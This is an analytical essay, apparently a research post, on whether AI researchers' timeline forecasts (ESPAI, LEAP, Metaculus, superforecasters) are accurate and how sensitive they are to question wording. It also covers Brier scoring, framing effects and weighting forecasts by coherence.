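Levermore scored only the respondents who named years, because the other group's shortest period was ten years and hadn't ended. That period has since ended, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two formats. The medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) allow a rough comparison.

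Adding up a group's probabilities gives the number of milestones it expected to be feasible by a given date. For mid-2026, the people asked for probabilities expected about 13 of the 32. The people given fixed probabilities and asked for years expected 18 or 19, assuming straight lines between the points they gave. The fixed-probabilities framing came closer on the total if at least 16 milestones were feasible by mid-2026. Ten or eleven were already feasible by 2023.

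Scoring only the milestones already known to have happened runs into the same selection problem, because the format with higher probabilities nearly always scores better when every event in the sample happened. On eight of these milestones, the people who named years had a Brier score of 0.19, against 0.28 for the people asked for probabilities. One of the first group's three median answers for each of the eight was exactly ten years, so the comparison needs no interpolation.

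If neither laundry folding nor telephone banking was feasible by mid-2026, adding them to the eight milestones would reverse the result in favor of the fixed-years framing. People who named years gave each a 90% chance by then, while people asked for probabilities gave them 55% and 40%. A proper comparison needs a panel to judge all 32 milestones as of mid-2026. That would take a few days and settle more about the two formats than another wave of the survey.

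### How other forecasters did

The researchers' record means little unless it is compared with that of other forecasters. The closest comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which included both superforecasters and specialists and took place in the same summer as the second ESPAI wave. Its questions about extinction were answered by 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risk, and 15 experts on existential risk generally.

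The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored its short-range forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did, giving them Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. The specialists had also given higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the actual results on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, compared with about 10% for the superforecasters.

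That summer, ESPAI respondents gave a median date of 2027 for AI to match the best entrants in a different contest, the Putnam. This doesn't show what chance they would have given an Olympiad gold by 2025, so the forecasts can't be compared directly. Still, people who expected AI to reach that level within five years are unlikely to have thought an Olympiad gold within three years was almost impossible. The researchers seem to have been less wrong than the superforecasters about contest mathematics.

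Experienced forecasters also find AI harder than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site that gives more weight to people with good records. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. Alexander notes that the AI questions may just have been harder.

A more recent group's forecasts were more accurate, though they covered a much shorter period. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey by the AI Digest about progress in 2025. Most had found the survey through the Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. They expected HLMI far sooner than ESPAI's respondents did, with half expecting it by 2030.

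| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

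Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, although the starting figure was a few months old and may have misled forecasters. The group underestimated progress on cybersecurity and revenue even though it strongly expected rapid progress.

This is evidence that people can forecast AI benchmarks a year ahead when they know the current score. ESPAI respondents did not have current scores to work from, and the 2016 group was forecasting six or more years ahead. The three groups answered different questions over different periods, so nobody can rank them fairly. The comparison does rule out the idea that researchers were uniquely bad at forecasting AI progress. Since 2022, all three groups have underestimated some kinds of progress, and the superforecasters were less accurate on mathematics than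 the specialists.

### From narrow tasks to HLMI and FAOL

Even a perfect record on narrow tasks would be limited evidence that forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are accurate. The scored forecasts cover about six years, while the 2023 respondents put HLMI 24 years away and full automation of labor (FAOL) 93 years away. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones.

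Epoch AI's review includes a small comparison between people who expected HLMI before 2030 and people who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast faster progress on the benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates had a slight advantage that was not statistically significant. A year of results therefore gave almost no evidence about which group was right about HLMI. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about how much those scores matter.

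Surprises on single tasks are also only weak evidence about when HLMI will arrive, because HLMI requires every task, including the slowest. If AI can do mathematics 24 years earlier than forecast but the slowest task is some kind of physical repair, HLMI arrives no sooner unless whatever sped up the mathematics also speeds up the repairs. General-purpose models make that more plausible than it would have been in 2016, since one system now does work that used to need many. An AI that can do research may also help to design better robots. But a good score on quicksort doesn't show how large these effects are.

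The 2023 respondents expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem three years after HLMI. AI solved one in 2026, and HLMI has plainly not arrived, so they were wrong about the order as well as the date. This is a reason to doubt their sense of which abilities come last, but it doesn't by itself show whether their 2047 forecast for HLMI is too early or too late.

The 2023 respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs as the last to become automatable, but AI has since exceeded their forecasts by the widest margin in these areas. Neither occupation has become fully automatable, because mathematicians do more than prove theorems and programmers do more than write code. But if respondents put FAOL in the next century largely because they expected that work to be difficult for AI, 2116 now looks too late, unless someone identifies another occupation that will take as long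 to automate.

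## Whether other forecasters answer more consistently

Other forecasters have no clearly better record on AI than the researchers, so the case for shifting weight to them rests largely on whether their answers depend less on wording. The usual candidates are superforecasters, expert panels that pay for careful work, and forecasting sites such as Metaculus. However, the most dramatic test of wording outside ESPAI used members of the public.

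### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this test alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes it in a podcast interview, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute recruited several hundred people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and asked them about the same risks as the tournament's experts and superforecasters. Their median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI by then. For extinction from any cause, superforecasters had said 1% and experts 6%, so the public's answer looked unremarkable.

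The institute then asked the same people again, this time for odds in the form "1 in X", and showed them eight or ten unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, with their true probabilities. The median chance of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

The second version both changed the format and added the examples, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Readers argued about this in the comments on the institute's 2023 post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The pseudonymous blogger titotal expected the odds format to have a large effect even with few examples, because people mostly meet odds in connection with lotteries and percentages in connection with elections. Another commenter suspected the examples were responsible, and proposed a test that would separate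 the two explanations, in which one group would see percentages with very unlikely events and another would see odds with common ones, such as rolling a five.

According to a follow-up by the institute, the examples are partly to blame. When the institute removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger suggests that these people may be badly calibrated, or that they may be using the lowest number available to say that the risk is tiny.

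The ratio between the public's estimates changed less than the estimates themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first version and 50% in the second. People seem to have had a rough idea of how much of the danger came from AI, but hardly any idea of how large the danger was.

This result bears more on the low probabilities in ESPAI than on its dates for HLMI. A 50% date concerns a probability in the middle of the scale, where "1 in 2" is as familiar as "50%", so the result doesn't mean that the date could move by a factor of 750,000. But the median chance of full automation of labor within 20 years was 2%, and nobody knows how many of the people who gave answers like that would have accepted "1 in 50" as a description of what they believed.

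### Experts and superforecasters have not taken this test

In the September 2024 interview, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the reference events on superforecasters or experts, though it might. In the 2023 discussion, an employee of the institute guessed that both groups would be less affected, because most of the experts already had well-thought-out views and superforecasters are used to reasoning with probabilities.

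That is a sensible guess, but the public's shift was so large that a much smaller one would still matter. titotal illustrated this with a hypothetical in which answering in odds lowers superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 instead of a million. Their 1% chance of extinction would then become 1 in 100,000, which would greatly change most policy arguments that cite the 1% figure.

The institute has continued to collect such estimates as percentages. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. It reports no comparison with estimates given as odds. The institute's researchers also studied answer formats in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, but those participants were also recruited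 online.

Evidence is also missing for AI researchers. ESPAI has tested how consistently they answer questions about dates, but its published waves report no test of whether their median answer of 5% for human extinction or a similar disaster would change if they were asked for odds instead of a percentage.

### A panel that spends longer

If hurried answers cause inconsistency, people who take more time should answer more consistently. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in June 2025, is the best place to check this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of five or six questions, planned to run for at least three years. The first three waves included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters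 and about 1,400 members of the public.

The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or seven to nine minutes a question. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, or about as long on each question as the median ESPAI respondent spent on their entire survey. These are probably underestimates, because the timer stops when someone leaves the page to look something up.

Panelists also have to explain their forecasts. The average expert explanation was 92 words long, and nearly half of the superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. ESPAI's payment doesn't depend on what people write.

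The extra work lowers participation. The institute's lists of experts contained 4,013 people, of whom 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. (The other experts came through other routes, including recommendations from people already invited.) That is half of ESPAI's response rate in 2023, though LEAP requires a much larger commitment. The rate in the industry group was 3.5%.

LEAP also shows that people's opinions can affect whether they answer a survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. The definition was broad and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both imbalances and found that the main results barely changed. This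 is mildly reassuring about ESPAI, where critics suspected the same kind of bias but nobody could measure it.

Giving forecasters time and money doesn't remove the influence of the question, however. LEAP gives panelists background figures, and at least one was wrong, or at least out of date. Panelists read that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, and their median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%. A later version of the source put the starting figure at about 4.1%. With that figure, panelists who expected use to grow ninefold would have forecast about 37%, while those who had a particular level in mind would still have said 18%. Showing each figure to half the panel would have distinguished these two possibilities, but everyone saw 2%.

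### The dispute over the scenario question

The best-documented problem with LEAP's wording came to light within days of the first report. The survey described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which the institute reported as the chances of slow and rapid progress.

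In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the list of scenarios had no option for little or no progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. Bouchard thought this was already close to human-level AI, and worried that calling it "slow" would raise everyone's expectations.

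Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that "best matching" covers anything below the slow scenario, so a panelist who expected stagnation could still answer correctly. Murphy added that more scenarios would make a long survey longer, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, pointed out that experts gave the slow scenario only 28%. If they had found it wildly ambitious for the lowest option, they would presumably have given it more.

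Bouchard's answer to Tereick is the strongest part of the critique. A high figure for the slow scenario would have suggested that panelists saw past the framing, and a low figure supposedly suggests that it didn't bother them, so no result could count as evidence of a problem. The only way to find out whether the framing affected the answers is to give some people a different list. Bouchard compared relying on one version to running a drug trial without a control group.

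Later results have considerably weakened the substance of Bouchard's position, though. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%. In that scenario, AI rarely produces novel, workable solutions to difficult problems, and the mathematics results of October 2026 already go beyond that. The scenario's household robots support Bouchard's position better, but "slow" now seems a fair name for much of what the scenario describes.

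### A share of votes is not a probability

Bouchard also noticed that panelists had forecast a share of votes, which differs from the probability of an event. A poll-watcher who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. titotal (2025) worked out the implications for LEAP in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

Let *p* be a panelist's probability that progress will be rapid. Let *a* be the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share she expects to choose it if it isn't. Her expected share is

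*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

With numbers like titotal's, *p* = 23%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, she should answer 36%. If she instead answers 23% with the same *a* and *b*, her probability of rapid progress is only about 4%. If she thinks just 5% of the panel would wrongly choose "rapid", the same answer implies a probability of about 21%.

The institute's original reading is right in one case, when panelists expect everyone to vote correctly. Then *a* is 100%, *b* is zero and the expected share equals *p*. The institute scores answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving the expected share, so the question makes sense as a scoring device. But answering it requires a calculation that few people are likely to do in the middle of a survey, after three and a half pages of scenarios.

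At least one superforecaster who took part, David Mathers, misread the question. He wrote that he took it to be about the chance of each scenario winning the most votes. A footnote in the report described the question in much the same way, but the main text presented the answers as the chance of rapid progress itself. titotal concluded that nobody can be sure which question the panelists answered, and this seems right. The episode is one of the few published examples of how superforecasters handle confusing wording, and it gives no reason to think they are immune to it.

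By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that a rapid scenario best matches the state of AI. It also changed the wording in the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, according to a comment there. Karger defended the indirect question, saying that it can be scored, whereas people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. He also said that the error had no large effect on the report's findings. titotal agreed that the error concerned one question out of 18, but proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate question about the panel's votes.

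Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's post about a later wave of LEAP left out the nuance of the full report.

### The 2026 dates

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and superforecasters gave the same chance. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

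These dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, so they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't. ESPAI's 2047 date has no such condition, so the comparison needs an adjustment. An expert with the median answers gives a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065 under that condition. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 turns those into 40% and 60%, which puts the overall 50% date at about 2057.

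The question is again about what panelists will say, so a forecaster who expects experts to argue for years about whether AGI has arrived should give a later date than for AGI itself. A footnote in the institute's post defines the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The post doesn't make clear which standard the panelists had in mind.

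The definition mentions "every" occupation, as ESPAI's question about full automation of labor does, yet the date is much earlier than 2116. LEAP leaves out physical work and a tenth of the tasks, so an earlier date is reasonable and isn't evidence that the panel resists the effect of the word. To test that, the institute would have to ask part of the panel about tasks and part about occupations, but its post reports only one wording.

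The same wave does allow a rough check of consistency, because the institute asked about one measure in two ways. METR, a research organisation, measures AI by the length of software task it can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. The institute asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and also when AI would reach eight hours.

| Group | Task length by end of 2026 | 50% date for eight hours |
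|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the experts expected it to more than double in about eight months. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only slightly more than one doubling. At the same pace, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The superforecasters' answers to these questions were more consistent, and the public's were the least consistent.

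These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because progress could slow down and the two medians may come from different people. They are still the closest thing in LEAP's published results to ESPAI's comparison of formats, and they slightly favour the superforecasters.

When LEAP repeated a question, though, superforecasters' average answer changed more than experts' did. In 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP asked panelists to spread their probability over ten levels of impact that AI might have by 2040. The average superforecaster's expected level rose by 0.39 and the average expert's by 0.20. Superforecasters may have responded faster to the news, which would be to their credit. Of the participants who answered both times, 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by as much. News that AI was advancing quickly can explain the upward moves more easily than the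 downward ones.

### Definitions and Metaculus

The dates Metaculus forecasters give also depend heavily on what the question requires. Bouchard noted in a comment on titotal's post that, in December 2025, they expected a "reliable and general household robot" in mid-2032. Bouchard took this as a sign that LEAP's slow scenario, in which robots do chores in some homes by the end of 2030, was too ambitious.

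The two descriptions differ, though. LEAP's robots are slower than most people, need a consistent environment and sometimes need human help. The Metaculus question sets many conditions that LEAP doesn't. Adding conditions can only delay a milestone, so a forecaster could expect LEAP's robots in 2030 and the Metaculus robot in 2032 without contradiction.

Other forecasts of household robots vary in the same way. Bouchard cites an expert panel from 2020 and 2021 that expected 47% of the time spent washing dishes to be automatable within ten years. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, expected a general-purpose humanoid for chores in about 2035. If both were labelled forecasts of "home robots", they would seem inconsistent, mostly because the label covers two different things.

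Comparisons between Metaculus questions can't reveal a framing effect, because forecasters there choose which questions to answer, whereas ESPAI assigns its questions at random. Two Metaculus questions may therefore attract different people as well as having different conditions.

Forecasters can interpret the same definition differently. In a later project by the institute, 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger of AI spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Yet they gave almost the same probability, 88% and 90%, that by 2100 AI would outdo human thinking in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Karger told Rodriguez that the two groups may have been picturing different things. The argument over LEAP's slow scenario showed that one person can see human-level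 AI where another sees a modest improvement.

### Who has been tested

| Group | Test of wording or format | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Tasks or occupations, and years or probabilities, in ESPAI | 50% dates 69 years apart, and waits of 17 or 34 years |
| Public | Percentages, then odds with examples | Extinction risk 750,000 times lower |
| Superforecasters | No comparable test reported | Unknown |
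| LEAP's experts | Tests promised in November 2025 | None reported in the two spring 2026 summaries |
| Metaculus forecasters | No random assignment of wordings | Unknown |

Researchers have tested only two groups for framing effects, and they found them in both. If AI Impacts had asked only about all tasks, and in only one format, ESPAI would have produced a single date with a narrow confidence interval, and its forecasts would look as consistent as LEAP's do now. Superforecasters may well be less sensitive to wording, given their practice with probabilities and the time they take, but nobody has tested this, so it shouldn't count as evidence in their favour.

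LEAP could replace the guess with evidence for fairly little effort. Murphy wrote in November 2025 that the institute was building tests of framing into the panel. Splitting 60 superforecasters into two groups of 30 would detect only a large effect, because forecasters' dates vary so much. But the panel answers questions every month, so the institute could give each person both versions of a question several months apart, in random order, and compare each person's two answers.

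## How much weight inconsistent answers deserve

AI researchers gave inconsistent answers when survey questions were worded differently. Other groups of forecasters haven't taken the same tests, so we can't use the inconsistency to decide which group to trust more. It still limits how much weight the dates researchers forecast deserve. How strict that limit is depends on which errors remain after analysts average thousands of answers.

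### What averaging removes

Suppose respondent *i* puts a milestone *yᵢ* years away. Taking logarithms is convenient here, because doubling a wait of 10 years then counts as much as doubling a wait of 50. A simple model splits the answer into three parts:

ln *yᵢ* = *bᵢ* + *w* + *eᵢ*

Here *bᵢ* is what the respondent believes, *w* is the effect of the question's wording, and *eᵢ* is personal noise, such as a slip or a preference for round numbers. Noise makes some answers too high and others too low, so it mostly cancels in a large average. That is why the forecasting team in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* started with plain means and medians. The wording effect doesn't cancel, because it is the same for everyone who reads the same question.

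In the 2023 survey, changing the answer format moved the forecast far more than sampling error would. Among the people who named years for HLMI, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance ran from 7 to 50 years. If the natural logarithms of the answers roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.95. Dividing that by the square root of 875, the number of people, gives an uncertainty of about 0.03 in their average, which is about 3%, or eight months on a 20-year wait. Switching to the other answer format doubled the wait. If AI Impacts surveyed a hundred times as many people, the eight months would shrink to less than one, but the difference between formats would remain.

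Random assignment shows how much answers differ between two wordings, but not how much each wording shifts answers away from what respondents believe. Both wordings could shift answers in the same direction, in which case the underlying belief would lie outside the range of 17 to 34 years.

The model is also based on the assumption that there is a belief to find. Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree. Much of the dispute about discounting the forecasts is about whether experts have such a belief.

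### An illustrative calculation

ESPAI's two experiments give rough sizes for the wording effect. The waits were 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations, and the two answer formats gave 17 and 34 years for all tasks. For illustration only, treat both gaps as wording effects on a single belief. The midpoint between the milestones on a log scale is √(24 × 93), or about 47 years. Each milestone lies half of ln(93/24), or 0.68, from that midpoint, and each format adds or subtracts half of ln(34/17), or 0.35. If the format matters equally for both milestones, four versions of the question would give these waits:

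| Milestone | Format | Wait for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Naming years | 17 years |
| All tasks | Giving probabilities | 34 years |
| All occupations | Naming years | 66 years |
| All occupations | Giving probabilities | 131 years |

The first two rows are real results. The other two follow from the assumption, though 66 years is close to the 70 years the typical respondent gave for full automation.

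The spread of the four answers around their midpoint is √(0.68² + 0.35²) = 0.76, a factor of about 2.1. Dividing and multiplying 47 years by that factor gives a range of roughly 22 to 101 years, or 2045 to 2124. The range could easily be too narrow, since AI Impacts tried only two wordings of each kind and a third might have moved the answers further.

The weight such a source deserves depends on what other sources are available. If the estimates are independent and have no known bias, the standard rule is to weight each in proportion to 1 / (spread)². Suppose the other source has a spread of 0.5, meaning it is usually right to within a factor of about 1.6.

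| Assumption | Researchers' spread | Other source's spread | Researchers' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gaps are wording effects | 0.76 | 0.50 | 30% |
| The other source turns out to be just as sensitive to wording | 0.76 | 0.76 | 50% |
| Only the answer format is a wording effect | 0.35 | 0.50 | 68% |
| As in the first row, but each source also has its own forecasting error of 1.0 | 1.26 | 1.12 | 44% |

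The researchers' weight rises from 30% to 68% if "all tasks" and "all occupations" describe different events. The 68% then applies only to the 24-year forecast for HLMI, and the late date for full automation doesn't count against it. So the size of the discount depends mostly on how respondents understood "task", which nobody has established.

The last row accounts for large forecasting errors unrelated to wording. When these errors are independent between the two sources, a wording effect matters less. If both sources make the same error, for instance because everybody expects a breakthrough that never comes, the weight goes back to 30%, since moving weight between the sources doesn't reduce an error they share.

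Inconsistent answers are not by themselves a reason to expect the milestone earlier or later. Giving the researchers' forecasts less weight only moves a reader towards the other source's estimate.

### Whether coherent people forecast better

Critics usually take conflicting answers as a sign that the people giving them are poor forecasters, which is a broader objection than saying the forecasts need a wider range. Psychologists have generally found this link in studies of individuals.

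In theory, coherence and accuracy should be linked, because answers that are all correct can't contradict each other. But coherent answers can still be wrong, and for a long time experiments found little connection between the two. *How generalizable is good judgment?* describes most measures of coherence and accuracy as "loosely coupled", with mixed results across studies.

*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) reports a more sensitive test with 45 poker novices, 37 amateurs and 186 experts. Participants estimated how often various three-card combinations would turn up in 1,000 deals, and answered matching questions about coloured balls in an urn. Each set of questions covered every possibility exactly once, so a coherent person's estimates would add up to 1,000. To avoid a built-in correlation, the team compared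 coherence on one set with accuracy on a different one. Of the 30 correlations calculated for each group, 25 were significantly positive among novices, 16 among amateurs and 27 among experts, and none was significantly negative. The team attributes earlier null results to small studies missing a link that is real but sometimes weak.

The evidence from real forecasting is at least as good. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a questionnaire on how well people apply the rules of probability. People with higher scores were more accurate in three forecasting tournaments, and the scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal measure the team collected. The pattern may also hold for AI forecasting systems. The company FutureSearch compared nine of them and found that the more consistent ones were more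 accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

If people who give coherent answers forecast more accurately, giving their forecasts more weight should improve the group forecast. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* points out that uninformed forecasters can distort an equally weighted average.

Weighting by coherence means that the further a person's answers are from being coherent, the less that person counts in the average. For example, someone might say there is a 70% chance that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, a 20% chance that it was Buzz Aldrin, and a 60% chance that it was one or the other. The first two answers add up to 90%, which contradicts the third. The nearest coherent answers are 60%, 10% and 70%. Each differs from the original by 10 percentage points, or 0.1, so the distance between the two sets of answers is √(3 × 0.1²), or about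 0.17.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, tested weighting by coherence on two older data sets. In one, 58 students had judged related statements on 60 topics, such as the moon landing. In the other, 2,858 people had worked out probabilities from statistics about imaginary turtles. At best, the method cut the average error by 21% for general knowledge and 38% for the turtle problems. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied weights of this general kind to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from some 16,000 people, and accuracy improved significantly.

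### Why this doesn't carry over easily

Collins and colleagues suggest two reasons why the weights help. In the turtle problems, the rules of probability lead to the right answer, so anyone who applies them is both coherent and correct. Knowing the rules isn't enough to answer the moon landing questions, but people who know that it was Armstrong will answer coherently without trying, so coherence helps to identify them. This works best when related questions are far apart, because people who don't know the answer then find it harder to stay consistent.

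The second reason doesn't apply to HLMI, because nobody knows when it will arrive. A coherent respondent may have thought hard about the question, or may just be good with percentages. The first reason applies in part, because a forecaster has to combine the chances of several developments. Coherence therefore deserves some weight here, but probably less than in the experiments.

Another limitation is that coherence on one question predicted accuracy on others much less well. When Collins and colleagues weighted people by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the gains were small, and they nearly vanished when related questions were placed side by side. In the turtle study, four participants answered 50% to everything. Their answers were perfectly coherent, so they sometimes received the heaviest weights, even though they were wrong by about 25 percentage points on average.

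Some psychologists doubt that coherence matters much. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue that little evidence shows incoherence harms people. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied men's beliefs about PSA testing, which screens for prostate cancer, and found no sign that beliefs that broke the rules of probability led to economic loss. *Accuracy and Coherence*, an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, adds that the two goals can conflict. A sensible person with limited time may risk some contradictions to get more accurate answers, so contradictions don't prove irrationality.

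These are good objections to calling the researchers irrational, but a weaker defence of the dates. A person can hold two incompatible estimates of a medical risk without difficulty, whereas a reader who wants a year for HLMI has to resolve the conflict between 17 and 34.

The larger difficulty is that these studies all compare individuals, whereas ESPAI's inconsistency is between groups, so analysts can't use the 69-year gap to identify the more coherent researchers. They have to look for contradictions within each person's answers instead. Grace and colleagues did this in the crudest way when they threw out probabilities that fell over time. They could also drop or down-weight the other answers from the 206 people who gave those probabilities, or add a few questions from the coherence questionnaire to the next wave.

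The research also doesn't justify moving weight from researchers to superforecasters because of inconsistency alone. Collins and colleagues cite evidence that superforecasters score higher than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence, which counts in their favour. But *Assessing near-term accuracy* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 short-range questions in the 2022 tournament, so any greater coherence gave the superforecasters no visible advantage there.

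### Pooling tasks and occupations

Adamczewski combines the two dates into a pooled forecast that reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103, and would rather people quoted the 20% and 80% years than the 50% year. This range of 25 to 80 years is not far from the 22 to 101 years in the illustrative calculation, which is unsurprising because both are compromises between the milestones.

There is a formal argument for doing this, although Adamczewski doesn't use it. Zhu, Newall and colleagues cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. In 2023, respondents gave an average chance of 34.7% for HLMI within 20 years and 12.3% for full automation. If HLMI implies full automation, the nearest coherent pair is 23.5% for both. Adding up the Brier scores of the two forecasts, where lower is better, gives:

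| Within 20 years | Score with 34.7% and 12.3% | Score with 23.5% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither milestone arrives | 0.136 | 0.110 |
| Only full automation arrives | 0.890 | 0.640 |
| Both arrive | 1.196 | 1.170 |

Pooling gives a lower total penalty in every row, but it doesn't guarantee a better forecast for each milestone. If neither milestone arrives, 12.3% was a better forecast of full automation than the pooled 23.5%, and if both arrive, 34.7% was a better forecast of HLMI. In both of these cases, the gain from pooling is also tiny compared with the penalty for being wrong about whether the milestones arrive. The proof doesn't apply if respondents were thinking of two different events, or if the HLMI group's instruction to assume undisrupted science made a real difference.

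Adamczewski argues for a single forecast because publishing two dates lets readers pick the one that suits them. Keeping conflicting answers separate would also mean separating the two answer formats, which AI Impacts has always pooled. By that logic, it should publish four dates for the automation of everything, which nobody proposes.

One can reply that the formats plainly ask about the same thing, while the milestones may not. The pooled date of 2073 also depends on how the answers are weighted. More than twice as many people answered about tasks as about occupations, and Adamczewski resampled the occupation answers to give each milestone equal weight. The date would have been earlier if each respondent had counted once. Weighting the milestones equally is reasonable if nobody knows which wording is better, but the date then reflects that ignorance at least as much as researchers' views.

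Jeffrey Heninger, who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 surveys, draws a more pessimistic conclusion. He would round the 2116 date for full automation to "maybe never", because the survey wasn't built to measure expectations beyond 2100. He is therefore unsure whether the median researcher expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the foreseeable future or thinks it might never come. He says HLMI sounds more like AGI, but full automation may be the better stand-in if respondents pictured HLMI as doing narrow, well-specified tasks, because most people worried about AGI have in mind a system that can do an AI researcher's job.

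This is a fair reading of how little the two dates establish, but "maybe never" is too strong for the typical respondent. People asked to name years could answer "never", and the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 70 years. "Maybe never" does fit the sizeable minority who gave a zero chance even within 50 years. Heninger still thinks it is useful to know what researchers expect, whether or not they are right, and for that purpose the uncertainty about what they meant is a bigger problem than any doubt about their forecasting.

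### Too little thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the answers reflect little real belief. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he quotes the first wave's forecasts of 121 years for all occupations and 44 for all tasks. He thinks people give such answers when they have to estimate something they can't estimate and have a sense of which answer sounds respectable. He writes that most talk about AGI being near or far comes from "no models" rather than from wrong ones.

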